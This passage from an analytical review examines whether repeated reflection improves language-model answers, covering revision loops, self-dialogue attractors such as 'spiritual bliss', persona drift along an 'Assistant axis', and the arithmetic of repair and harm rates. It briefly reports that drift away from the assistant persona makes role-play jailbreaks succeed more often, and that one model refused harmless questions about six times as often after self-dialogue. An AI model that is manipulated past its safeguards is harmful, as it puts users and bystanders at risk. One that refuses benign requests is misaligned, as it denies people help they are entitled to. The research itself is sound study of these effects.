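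In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) defend a strong version of the rewriting view. They argue that without outside information a model's revision "cannot reduce uncertainty about the target", and that reflection amounts to answering again with the old answer in view. They tested five models on 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning and on guessing the reviewer's rating from each of 908 film reviews. For each model, they compared revision with a fresh second attempt.

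On the multiple-choice questions, revision was no better than a fresh attempt for four of the models and two points worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the film reviews, revision moved all five models' ratings further from the true ones. A newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent on the multiple-choice questions after revision. When Tao and colleagues extended the loop to five passes for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, almost nothing changed after the first revision. They overlook one exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on a third task, about the order of events. It scored 54.8 per cent with revision and 53.0 with a fresh attempt, a statistically significant gain.

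The results support the claim that revision often fails, but they count against the explanation that it fails for lack of new information. People who followed the same instructions, with no outside facts, improved from 83.0 to 88.0 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, so a lack of outside information cannot be the whole reason the models did not improve. The models also revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some information about where their mistakes were.

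The models often lacked a better answer. When Tao and colleagues told them which answers were wrong, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large fixed about 17 per cent of them, half of what choosing at random among the three remaining options would achieve. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41 per cent. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) takes this kind of test further by giving small models the correct answer. A model that still can't repair its reasoning is failing to use information it has, and is unlikely to succeed without the answer.

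Some of the damage came from the instructions. Tao and colleagues presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When they instead asked it to revise film ratings only if it found a specific error, it revised far less often and its revisions did less harm, though they still did some.

The information argument is right that reflection cannot supply a fact missing from both the prompt and the weights, as when ChatGPT double-checked a court case it had invented. When the model already has what it needs for a better answer, more steps can help if it uses them to work on the problem. In the exchange about the broken promise, the first reflection found the unsupported premise without any new facts. But no number of rounds could reveal whether the friend had told anyone else about her wish.

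### Ten rounds with three small models

A model might exhaust the information it has in a round or two and then repeat itself. DeVilling tested this in October 2025 with 144 sequences of ten rounds each. The sequences covered three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and four kinds of task: arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half the sequences, the model only reread and revised its own text. In the other half, it also received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or verification of a fact.

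His main measure was edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. He scaled it for length, so that 0 means no change and 1 means a completely different text. Without the outside check, the average change fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a drop of 55 per cent. The drop was 84 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, 59 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 37 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the check, the change rose from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four, an increase of 28 per cent.

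DeVilling concludes that a model revising its own text without outside input approaches a fixed point, and that outside input makes the text start changing again. The average across the three models makes the fixed point look clearer than it is. He counted a sequence as settled once the change averaged less than 0.05 over three rounds, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences met that standard. Gemini was still changing its text by 0.167 per round in rounds six and seven, nearly twice the three-model average.

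The effect of the outside check is also hard to interpret. A calculation or a looked-up fact gives the model new material to include, so the wording will change whether or not the answer improves. DeVilling reports that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly in the unchecked sequences, and that wrong answers persisted as the text settled. That would be good evidence for the rewriting view, but he gives no accuracy figures and doesn't report whether the check improved accuracy.

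The instructions are a bigger problem. DeVilling told the models to improve or correct their previous output "without adding new information", except when they received the outside check. The models followed this instruction in more than 98 per cent of rounds. His online summary, *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, gives the instruction as "review and improve" and omits the restriction. Under the full instruction, a model is allowed to fix a sum but not to offer a new reason, a counterexample or a distinction, the main things one would hope to get from reflection on a conceptual question. The experiment therefore could not have found new ideas even if the models were able to produce them.

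### Ten rounds on a scientific abstract

In July 2026 Wu and colleagues ran a similar loop with a much stronger model. GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from ICML, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. The average change in each round closely followed a curve that falls quickly and then levels off:

Δₜ ≈ A e^(−kt) + c, with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070

Here Δₜ is the edit distance between version t and the next one, as a share of the longer text. The constant c is the level at which the changes stop shrinking, and k sets how fast they approach it. Because e^(−0.923) is about 0.40, the gap between the change and c shrinks to about 40 per cent of its previous size each round. The curve puts the change at 6.6 per cent of the text in the first round, 3.0 in the second, 1.6 in the third and 1.1 in the fourth, approaching 0.7 per cent in later rounds. In an abstract of 1,500 characters,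 0.7 per cent is about ten characters a round.

Those figures come from the model's default setting, which leaves some randomness in its choice of tokens. Wu and colleagues also ran the test with the randomness, or temperature, set to zero. Every abstract then went through at least one round unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. In the last round 8 per cent still changed, compared with 44 per cent at the default setting. The abstracts stayed close to a stable form, with small edits appearing and disappearing between rounds.

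Wu and colleagues tested whether the settled texts were also better by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts from the zero-temperature runs. It rated the tenth revision best every time. The average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 after one round and to 5.0 after ten, and the scores for clarity and conciseness rose too. All three versions got full marks for technical accuracy.

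The later part of that rise is suspicious. At zero temperature the abstracts had nearly stopped changing after one or two rounds, yet the style score rose more between the first and tenth revisions than in the first round, when most of the editing happened. Wu and colleagues do not report shuffling the versions or hiding their order, so Gemini may have favoured whichever version appeared to be the latest, and model judges have other biases as well. With ten abstracts and no human readers, the comparison is some evidence that the first round of editing helped, but very little evidence that ten rounds are better than two.

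If the abstracts improved, it was not through insight in the sense that matters here, because the prompt ruled that out. Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim, method and result, add no new information, avoid unnecessary paraphrase and leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal. They also switched off the model's reasoning before it answers. These instructions are sensible for a copy editor, and a good one following them would also make most changes on the first pass and very few by the tenth. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5 can stop editing when it has finished, but it did not test what the model would do if asked repeatedly to find the weakest step in an argument.

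### What a settled text can show

Edit distance measures how much the wording changes, which can differ from how much the claims change. A thorough paraphrase can change most of the characters without changing any of the claims. Inserting "not" into "it is wrong to break the promise" reverses the claim but adds only four characters, counting the space. In a 1,500-character answer, that is a change of under 0.3 per cent, well within the 2 per cent that Wu and colleagues allow for a text that has approximately settled.

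A model's wording can also keep changing after its reasoning has stopped progressing. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that get stuck within a single chain of thought, not in a revision loop. They grouped the sentences by the model's internal activity and found that the model often began to cycle through the same few groups while its wording still varied, and repeated itself word for word only later. A character-based measure such as edit distance would have missed the start of the loop. DeVilling partly guards against this by also tracking a numerical measure of meaning, which fell in the same way as edit distance.

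Even a perfect measure of meaning would not show that a loop has stalled, because a right answer should also stop changing. An experimenter also has to show that the model left mistakes it could have found. DeVilling says such mistakes remained but omits the figures that would prove it.

Neither experiment found that the prose became more elaborate. DeVilling writes that the text in such loops becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but he measured neither persuasiveness nor confidence, and the answers stayed about the same length. In Wu and colleagues' test, Gemini rated the final abstracts as more concise than the originals. Both experiments instructed the models to keep to the content they already had, and under those instructions the prose stabilized. A user who keeps asking for deeper reflection on a broken promise sets no such limit, and in that case the text may move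 toward an attractor instead.

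## The view that repeated reflection drifts into a model's own style

In the best-known case of drift, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, connected two copies of the model and let them talk without a task. The copies soon began to discuss consciousness, then thanked each other at length, and ended by exchanging mantras, symbols and almost empty messages. Anthropic called this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes how the company tested the models.

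### From spiritual bliss to endless goodbyes

Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish describe how they came across the pattern at Anthropic in *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. Fish had tried to lead the models as little as possible, and nearly all the conversations took the same course. Bowman wrote prompts meant to bring out the apocalyptic prophecy he had seen in transcripts online, but he got almost none of it and kept finding bliss. Two copies with a subject to discuss would talk about it until they reached a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and then move into bliss. In very long conversations, the excitement gave way to calm and then to many blank turns, followed by perhaps a single candle emoji.

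Ko and Geiping, citing the system card, report that this progression occurred in more than 90 per cent of conversations. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, the word "consciousness" came up in every conversation.

Later Claude models behave differently. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic had each of several models hold 200 conversations with itself, each 30 turns long and opening with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50 per cent), Opus 4.6 the performative side of the exchange (46 per cent), and Mythos Preview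 its own uncertainty (50 per cent).

In 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, the copies finished with long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Anthropic found no such endings in any model from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 usually dwindled to exchanging single emoji, while 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

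The change of topic is probably smaller than the percentages suggest. Mythos Preview's uncertainty was mostly about its own experiences, so many of its conversations about uncertainty could just as well have been counted as being about consciousness. In a typical one, a copy began by asking the other what its experience was like and requesting an unrehearsed answer. In one published transcript, a copy remarks that its partner's calm acceptance of uncertainty might be "the equanimity-shaped thing I reach for" because it sounds mature. That is a shrewd criticism of solemn prose, but in the published excerpts neither copy proposes a way to tell real equanimity from the imitation. They write a sonnet on the subject, then spend several turns saying goodbye.

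Newer cards may not continue the series, since the contents lists of Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) include no section on self-dialogue.

### Debates that end in a model's own manner

Two copies of a model with no task have little to talk about except each other, which may explain why they end up talking about themselves. Ko and Geiping instead had pairs of models debate for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against public policies.

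To compare the debates, they turned every message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtracted the average embedding for the topic:

x = e − ē

Here e is a message's embedding, ē is the average embedding of all messages on that topic, and x = e − ē captures how the message differs from the others. In self-dialogue, the models' messages began in roughly the same region and moved apart over the turns, until each model's final messages occupied a separate region, which Ko and Geiping call a basin.

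They measured the separation with a basin score:

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's final messages from their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between one of A's final messages and one of B's, where B is the model closest to A. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model's basin is separate from its nearest neighbour's.

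That threshold proves very little, because the score cannot fall below 1. If D is the distance between the two centres, then d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D², which gives

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

If two models' final messages had the same centre and spread, nobody could tell them apart by position. D would then be 0, W(B) would equal W(A), and the score would be 2. Four of the eight models (Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus) scored below 2. Even a high score can arise because a model's own messages lie unusually close together.

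Other results are stronger evidence for the basins. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with different random choices of tokens, the models returned to similar regions. The models still separated when both copies were neutral discussants, so the instruction to take sides had not produced the regions. A model judge that scored each message for conversational traits also found clear differences between the models. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, with remarks such as "The conversation was real and constrained." Grok agreed least and rebutted most. Nemotron scored 0.84 out of 1 for both intensity and agreement but only 0.03 for rebuttal, so its copies seem to have become more and more emphatic about something neither disputed.

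So a model's long debates do seem to take on its characteristic style. Ko and Geiping's method can't show whether the debates also drift off their subject, because they removed each topic's average before making any comparisons. Two debates could stay on their separate subjects and still end up in the same basin. Ko and Geiping also had each model answer a questionnaire about the topic after every turn, on a scale from 1 to 5. Neutral copies of Grok settled on the supportive side and copies of Claude Haiku settled below the midpoint, but neither kept moving toward an extreme.

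In a debate between different models, one can draw the other toward its own manner. Ko and Geiping measured this for each topic as

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

where s_A and s_B are the points at which models A and B end when each debates a copy of itself, and m is the point at which A ends when it debates B. If α is 0, A has moved no closer to B's usual endpoint. If α is 1, it has moved the whole distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku least, with 0.27. These figures overstate the influence somewhat. A model that repeated a debate with a copy of itself would end at a slightly different point by chance, and on average the formula counts part of that difference as movement toward B. But the trait scores point the same way. Models that debated Claude Haiku commented on the conversation more than they did with copies of themselves,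 and partners of Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

### When drift changes behaviour

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* tests whether a long self-dialogue changes the opinions a model states and the requests it refuses, which would matter more than a change in its prose alone. The researchers ran five 60-message conversations between two copies of each of seven models. They told each copy that it was an AI agent in dialogue with another and had "complete freedom to explore any topic". A model judge then placed each conversation in one of the six ordered phases, the last two of which count as bliss.

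Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached those two phases before the conversation was half over and stayed there, so bliss is not limited to Anthropic's models. The other three models, Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly stayed in earlier phases, though they could drift in other directions. One pair of Groks became absorbed in an apparently invented court case about a flood and began message after message with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano went from a poem to a creation myth about a "First Weaver" and then to advice on formatting it as a PDF.

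The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation, probably because the two groups were counting different things. Anthropic describes bliss as capitals, infinity symbols and festive emoji. In the example from the *Worldviews* experiments, Sonnet 4.5 ends with lines such as "In peaceful silence and deep recognition", which are meditative but contain none of those. The opening instructions also differed, and the invitation to explore whatever "calls to you" may have encouraged a spiritual answer. The judge was a copy of Sonnet 4.5, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact phase.

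The researchers then put each finished conversation into the model's context and gave it questionnaires designed for people. One measures agreement with 18 statements such as "I tend to see the world as pretty safe." Without a conversation in context, the models on average rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 people did. With one in context, their ratings rose on all four scales, toward the human range. On a longer survey, they became more likely to endorse moral relativism, determinism and the idea that nature is conscious, and less likely to endorse mechanistic explanation. The opening instruction alone changed some of these answers, but the full conversation changed more of them and had a larger effect.

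The researchers also sent the models 300 harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and pharmacy. After a self-dialogue, the share of safe responses rose in all five models that had room to improve. The rise was large for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modest for Grok and very small for GPT-4.1 nano. Because a model can look safer just by refusing everything, the researchers also sent some of the models 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of these than before, but Grok refused about six times as many.

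So drift can change what a model does, sometimes for the better, but the spiritual content may have had little to do with the improvement. Conversations that reached bliss produced larger gains than those that did not, but the two groups came mostly from different models, which may explain the difference. DeepSeek also became less likely to comply with harmful requests when the researchers opened its conversations with an arithmetic problem and the copies did sums instead.

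A safer response is an improvement, but it is poor evidence of insight into what the copies had been discussing. The surveys recorded which positions a model endorsed after the conversation, and a model can come to endorse moral relativism without having met a good argument for it. Such changes can be hard to judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of the longer survey without its self-dialogue in context, but declined all 42 with it. Its stated reason was that the conversation had established that it had no privileged access to truth about its own nature. That is a reasonable view about introspection, but it doesn't justify declining the many questions about politics, morality and the universe. A model can weigh arguments about the distribution of power, for example, without introspecting.

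### Small biases that accumulate

The most popular explanation for why conversations drift comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to what happened when people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph, then repeatedly asked it to reproduce its own copy. Each copy differed slightly from the last, and after hundreds of rounds the people in the picture had turned into grotesque caricatures of black people. Alexander suggests that the model has a slight bias toward adding diversity, too small to notice in one picture, which builds up when the model works from its own output. In the same way, he thinks, training gave Claude a friendly, compassionate and open-minded character that is "kind of a hippie", with a slight leaning toward talk of consciousness and bliss. Claude still stays on topic when asked about flatworm genetics,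 but when two copies have nothing else to discuss, each reinforces the other's leaning until they talk about little else.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let s be the strength of some tendency in a message, and suppose that each new message carries over a fraction a of the previous message's strength and adds a small push b of its own:

sₜ₊₁ = a × sₜ + b

If each round multiplies the tendency's strength by a and the model's bias then adds b, the tendency levels off at b / (1 − a) when a is less than 1 and grows without limit when a is 1 or more. With b at 1, it levels off at 2 when a is 0.5 and at 10 when a is 0.9, so the same bias has a larger effect when more of each message comes from the one before. A user who brings new facts or keeps returning to the question lowers a, which may be why people don't notice the tendency in ordinary use.

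This account explains why a model can sound normal in a single answer and strange after thirty turns, but it does not easily explain the order of events. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, objected that a tendency that feeds on itself should grow more and more manic, yet the conversations calm down. Fish added that self-reinforcing talk about consciousness should lead to ever deeper philosophy, but the conversations change direction several times, and the copies leave philosophy for gratitude. A single quantity that rises and levels off cannot produce these stages.

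Part of the sequence may come from the set-up. The copies must keep replying after they have run out of things to say, and a polite assistant thanks its partner at the end of a conversation. If both are equally polite and neither can leave, they will keep thanking each other, and their messages will get shorter as they have less reason to send them. Mythos Preview's circular talk about being unable to stop fits this explanation well. The set-up would explain the gratitude and the near-silence, but it leaves open why Claude's farewells turned into mantras rather than small talk.

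Alexander's account is also hard to refute as it stands, because one can always attribute Opus 4's drift to bliss and Opus 4.6's drift to remarks about performance to different biases. To test the account, someone would have to measure a model's biases in single answers, then use them to predict where its conversations will end. Bowman and Fish thought the general idea was about right but could not say why this particular bias prevailed. Claude's versions differ in their training data and in most stages of their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause.

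### An assistant with an unfinished character

A second explanation comes from "The Void," a post by a writer known as nostalgebraist that Fish and Bowman discuss in the interview. On this account, nobody fully wrote the assistant character that a language model plays. Developers specified that the assistant should be helpful and harmless but said much less about the rest of its character, so the model fills the gap with what it learned from human writing and from its later training. In ordinary use, the task determines most of what the assistant does, but two assistants talking without a task have to improvise, and the writing they draw on about artificial minds meeting each other is full of consciousness, loneliness and transcendence.

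This helps explain the choice of subject, which Alexander's account attributes to an assumed bias. It also helps explain why bliss appears in models from several companies, since they all learned from much the same human writing. But shared training methods could produce the same resemblance, and an explanation that draws on all human writing can fit almost any ending, from mantras to a flood lawsuit.

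One version of the idea makes a risky prediction. Bowman thinks that descriptions of how Claude behaves can help cause that behaviour, because later models read them in training. The bliss finding attracted a lot of attention in 2025, so later models should have been more inclined to bliss, but the behaviour vanished in Anthropic's tests. Other changes in training may have outweighed the effect, but the publicity evidently wasn't enough to make bliss the default.

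### Moving away from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the internal activity of three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They instructed each model to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and an oracle, and recorded its average internal activity for each one. They then subtracted the average over these characters from the activity of the model's ordinary assistant character, which gave a direction called the Assistant axis. They could estimate how close the model was to its usual character by measuring how far the activity behind a reply extended along this axis.

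The researchers could also push a model along the axis by adding to its activity while it wrote. A moderate push away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities. Under a strong push, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen more often claimed a human life, with a birthplace and years of professional experience. Nobody had asked for mysticism, so Llama and Gemma seem to default to it when the assistant's usual restraint weakens. This is the most direct evidence about where such prose comes from, although the researchers tested neither Claude nor self-dialogue.

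To see whether ordinary conversation has the same effect, Lu and colleagues had other models play users for up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI. Messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own processes were among the most reliable causes. In one, the simulated user accused the model of "still hedging" and performing a routine about its training. In another, the user demanded to know what the air tastes like when the tokens run out. Requests to edit a text, explain something technical or complete a definite task kept the model near the Assistant end.

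Earlier drift seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The content of the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. A model that has drifted may therefore come most of the way back if the next request is plain. This fits poorly with the idea that bias builds up regardless of what the user types. But the simulated users were also responding to the conversation, and their messages may have grown stranger along with the replies. In self-dialogue this is bound to happen, because each copy's latest prompt is the other copy's reply.

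Lu and colleagues also found that the further a reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the next question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. When they kept the model's activity within the assistant's normal range, the rate of harmful answers to role-play prompts designed to get round the safeguards fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of ability. The conversations in the *Worldviews* experiments, by contrast, made models safer. The two findings are compatible because distance from the Assistant is not the only thing that affects safety. Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon lie about equally far from it, and the demon gives more harmful answers. A model might well become more careful if it drifts into serenity, but perhaps not if it drifts into the role of a user's only friend.

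The three accounts fit together fairly well. The unfinished character leaves room for drift, the model's biases favour certain directions, and prompts about the model itself make it less likely to keep to the assistant's usual manner. None of the accounts predicts the sequence of stages, and nobody has yet used them to predict a new attractor.

### From self-dialogue to a person's prompts

A person who asks a model to reflect on a broken promise differs from a second copy of the model because she has a question and can object or stop. Her messages do not grow more rapturous just because the model's do, unless she gets carried away. But if she only types "reflect more deeply" each time, she adds almost nothing, and after ten rounds the model has written nearly all the text in the context. Her conversation is then closer to the model talking to itself than it looks.

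The Mythos Preview card describes an informal experiment in which Anthropic's testers sent the model only "hi", over and over. For about seven turns it mostly remarked on the pattern. Then it began some form of entertainment, often a serial story, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round numbers. One story grew into a Shakespearean play with a cast of cows, a sloth and a resentful crow. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi".

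A model that was repeatedly sent "hi" wrote about ducks and candles, escalating on its own text without a second copy to return its enthusiasm. This supports the drift view. But the same model had mostly discussed its own uncertainty when talking to a copy of itself, so we can't predict from a self-dialogue which style a different repeated prompt will produce. "Reflect on your reasoning" might lead to a third style, or to none, since that prompt at least gives the model something to work on.

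The experiment in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* comes closer to a direct test, because the instruction came from a person and there was only one copy of the model. The researchers told seven models to "Focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Five models described an experience in all 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66 per cent. For comparison, the researchers asked for a continually extended history of Rome, asked for ideas about consciousness, or gave no first instruction. Six models described an experience in at most 2 per cent of these trials, but Claude Opus 4 did so in every trial with no first instruction.

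For those six models, neither a long text nor the topic of consciousness was enough to produce the effect. The instruction to attend to themselves did produce it, and led models from three companies to write in a similar style, full of references to presence, stillness and awareness. But the wording of the prompt contributed a good deal to that style. Its instructions were to stay with "the present state" and avoid abstract, third-person explanation, which rules out most of the language used to analyse an argument. The final question also invited a description of experience. Each trial had only one such instruction and one question, so the models had no earlier answer to improve.

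None of these experiments asked a model a question and then had it reflect on its answer round after round. The ten-round loops on abstracts and small tasks repeated the request, but they didn't allow new content, and the text settled. A direct test would take the same first answers to a set of unrelated questions and continue each with "reflect more deeply", with "find the weakest step and repair it", and with a plain request to rewrite. Answers to different questions should grow alike under all three prompts if repetition alone causes drift, but mainly under the first if the cause is turning the model's attention to itself. The work on the Assistant axis suggests the second outcome is more likely, and a user can easily act on it by asking what is wrong with the argument about promises, without mentioning the model.

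## Whether revision repairs more answers than it spoils

When a question has an answer key, we can measure what revision does without judging the prose. Each answer is right or wrong before and after a round, which gives four possible outcomes. The table counts them for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Zhang had the model answer the 1,319 school maths problems in GSM8K, then revise its answers once.

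| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

After revision, accuracy rose from 17.4 per cent (230 of 1,319 answers) to 43.0 per cent (567). The model corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (a recovery rate of 35.0 per cent) but spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones (a harm rate of 19.1 per cent), a loss that the overall accuracy figures don't show.

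Only the repaired and the spoiled answers change accuracy. If p is the accuracy of the first answers, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × h

The first term is the share of all questions that revision repairs, and the second is the share it spoils. For Llama-3.1-8B these are 381/1,319 and 44/1,319, so accuracy rose by 337/1,319, or 25.5 percentage points.

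A gain that large probably reflects weak first answers. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model in Zhang's experiment, at first solved only 21.7 per cent of the same problems. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), that model solved 88.7 per cent of a sample of 150 when made to reason step by step. Kamoi and colleagues objected to weak starting points like the one in Zhang's experiment.

### Why accurate models have more to lose

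Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, with a recovery rate of 35 per cent and a harm rate of 5 per cent. Revision repairs 35 of the 100 wrong answers but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90 to 89 per cent.

Something very similar to this happened to Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Its accuracy started at 89.3 per cent and fell by 1.1 points, because it repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159. Its recovery rate was 35.0 per cent, the same as the smaller Llama's on maths, and its harm rate was much lower, at 5.4 per cent. It still lost accuracy because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

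Rearranging the formula shows that revision raises accuracy only if

p < r / (r + h)

If revision corrects 35 per cent of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones, it breaks even when the model starts out 87.5 per cent accurate. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time gains only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it spoils. At 99 per cent, it must be more than 99 times. Some models meet this condition on some tasks. Gemini Pro, for example, spoiled no right answers on Stav and colleagues' logic formulas.

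### Twenty-nine models on three tests

Zhang tested 29 open models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which models judge whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Most models took all three tests. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. We would expect losses on BoolQ from the formula, because the models answered between 78 and 91 per cent of its questions correctly before revision.

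Twelve of the 20 BoolQ losses were under one point. Devstral 2, a programming model, lost the most, falling from 91.4 to 30.5 per cent. That is far below what guessing would score on yes/no questions, so the model may have reversed many of its answers or written many that the scoring program couldn't read, which Zhang counts as wrong. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained the most on Corr2Cause, rising from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent.

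The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers on BoolQ. One was neutral, two urged the model to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch, with a milder and a stronger version of each. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. The more forceful requests to switch repaired more answers but spoiled even more, which is a reason to worry about what a model does when a dissatisfied user presses it.

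If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, one remedy is to revise selectively. Zhang trained small programs, called gates, to decide from the first answer alone whether a revision was worth requesting, using signs such as the model's confidence and whether it had followed the answer format. The results were mixed:

| Model and test | First answer | Always revise | Revise when the gate says so |
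|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

On BoolQ, the gate turned a loss into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-Coder, it eliminated an improvement of almost 28 points. When Zhang chose among the three policies separately for each model and test, the chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. Training a gate also requires questions with known answers, which a user asking about broken promises doesn't have.

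Zhang acknowledges that stored answers were complete enough to recompute the counts for only two of the 82 cases. In one, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy did not change, because the scoring rule kept the first answer on 1,301 of the 1,319 problems, 432 times by default. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had run out of tokens on about half the problems before it finished its first attempt. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K rises to 36.1 per cent in the main results but falls from about 35.5 to 8.3 per cent in a separate set. Zhang calls the results for the gates exploratory, since many of them can't be traced to a test on fresh questions. The finding that revision often lowers accuracy on BoolQ is based on many models, but the figure for any one model could easily be wrong.

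### What happens over many rounds

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) proposed measuring the share of wrong answers that a model corrects and the share of right answers that it keeps, which are r and 1 − h. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, used these quantities to predict the result of repeated revision. If both rates stay the same from round to round, then

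pₜ₊₁ = pₜ × (1 − h) + (1 − pₜ) × r

where pₜ is the accuracy after t rounds. Accuracy stops changing when a round spoils as many answers as it repairs, which happens at

p* = r / (r + h)

This is the same as the break-even point. Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to p* by 1 − r − h, so that

pₜ = p* + (1 − r − h)ᵗ × (p₀ − p*)

If r is 35 per cent and h is 5 per cent, p* is 87.5 per cent, and each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap between accuracy and p*. The table shows the predicted accuracy for a low and a high starting accuracy.

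| Rounds of revision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak start | 20.0 | 47.0 | 63.2 | 72.9 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| Strong start | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.7 |

Both models end up at 87.5 per cent accuracy, one by improving and the other by getting worse. Accuracy then stays the same, but the answers keep changing. Each further round would spoil about 44 of 1,000 answers and repair about 44 others, so a user who stopped one round later would get a different set of mistakes. Weak models' answers do keep changing like this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruct-of-Reflection*, had models revise maths answers repeatedly with the help of a tool, and classed 89 per cent of Llama-2 7B's sequences of answers as unstable, but 94.3 per cent of GPT-4's as stable.

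Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the theory over five rounds with eight models and eight benchmarks, though not in every combination. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict curves that closely matched the measured ones. For Llama3-8B, the rates stayed nearly constant across rounds. When the researchers artificially set its starting accuracy at levels from 0 to 100 per cent, its accuracy always converged on the same final level. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt on GSM8K, its accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point.

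They overstate their result when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", on the grounds that no number of rounds can take accuracy past the limit. The limit depends on the two rates, which vary with the model, the task and the prompt, and it approaches 100 per cent when the harm rate is close to zero.

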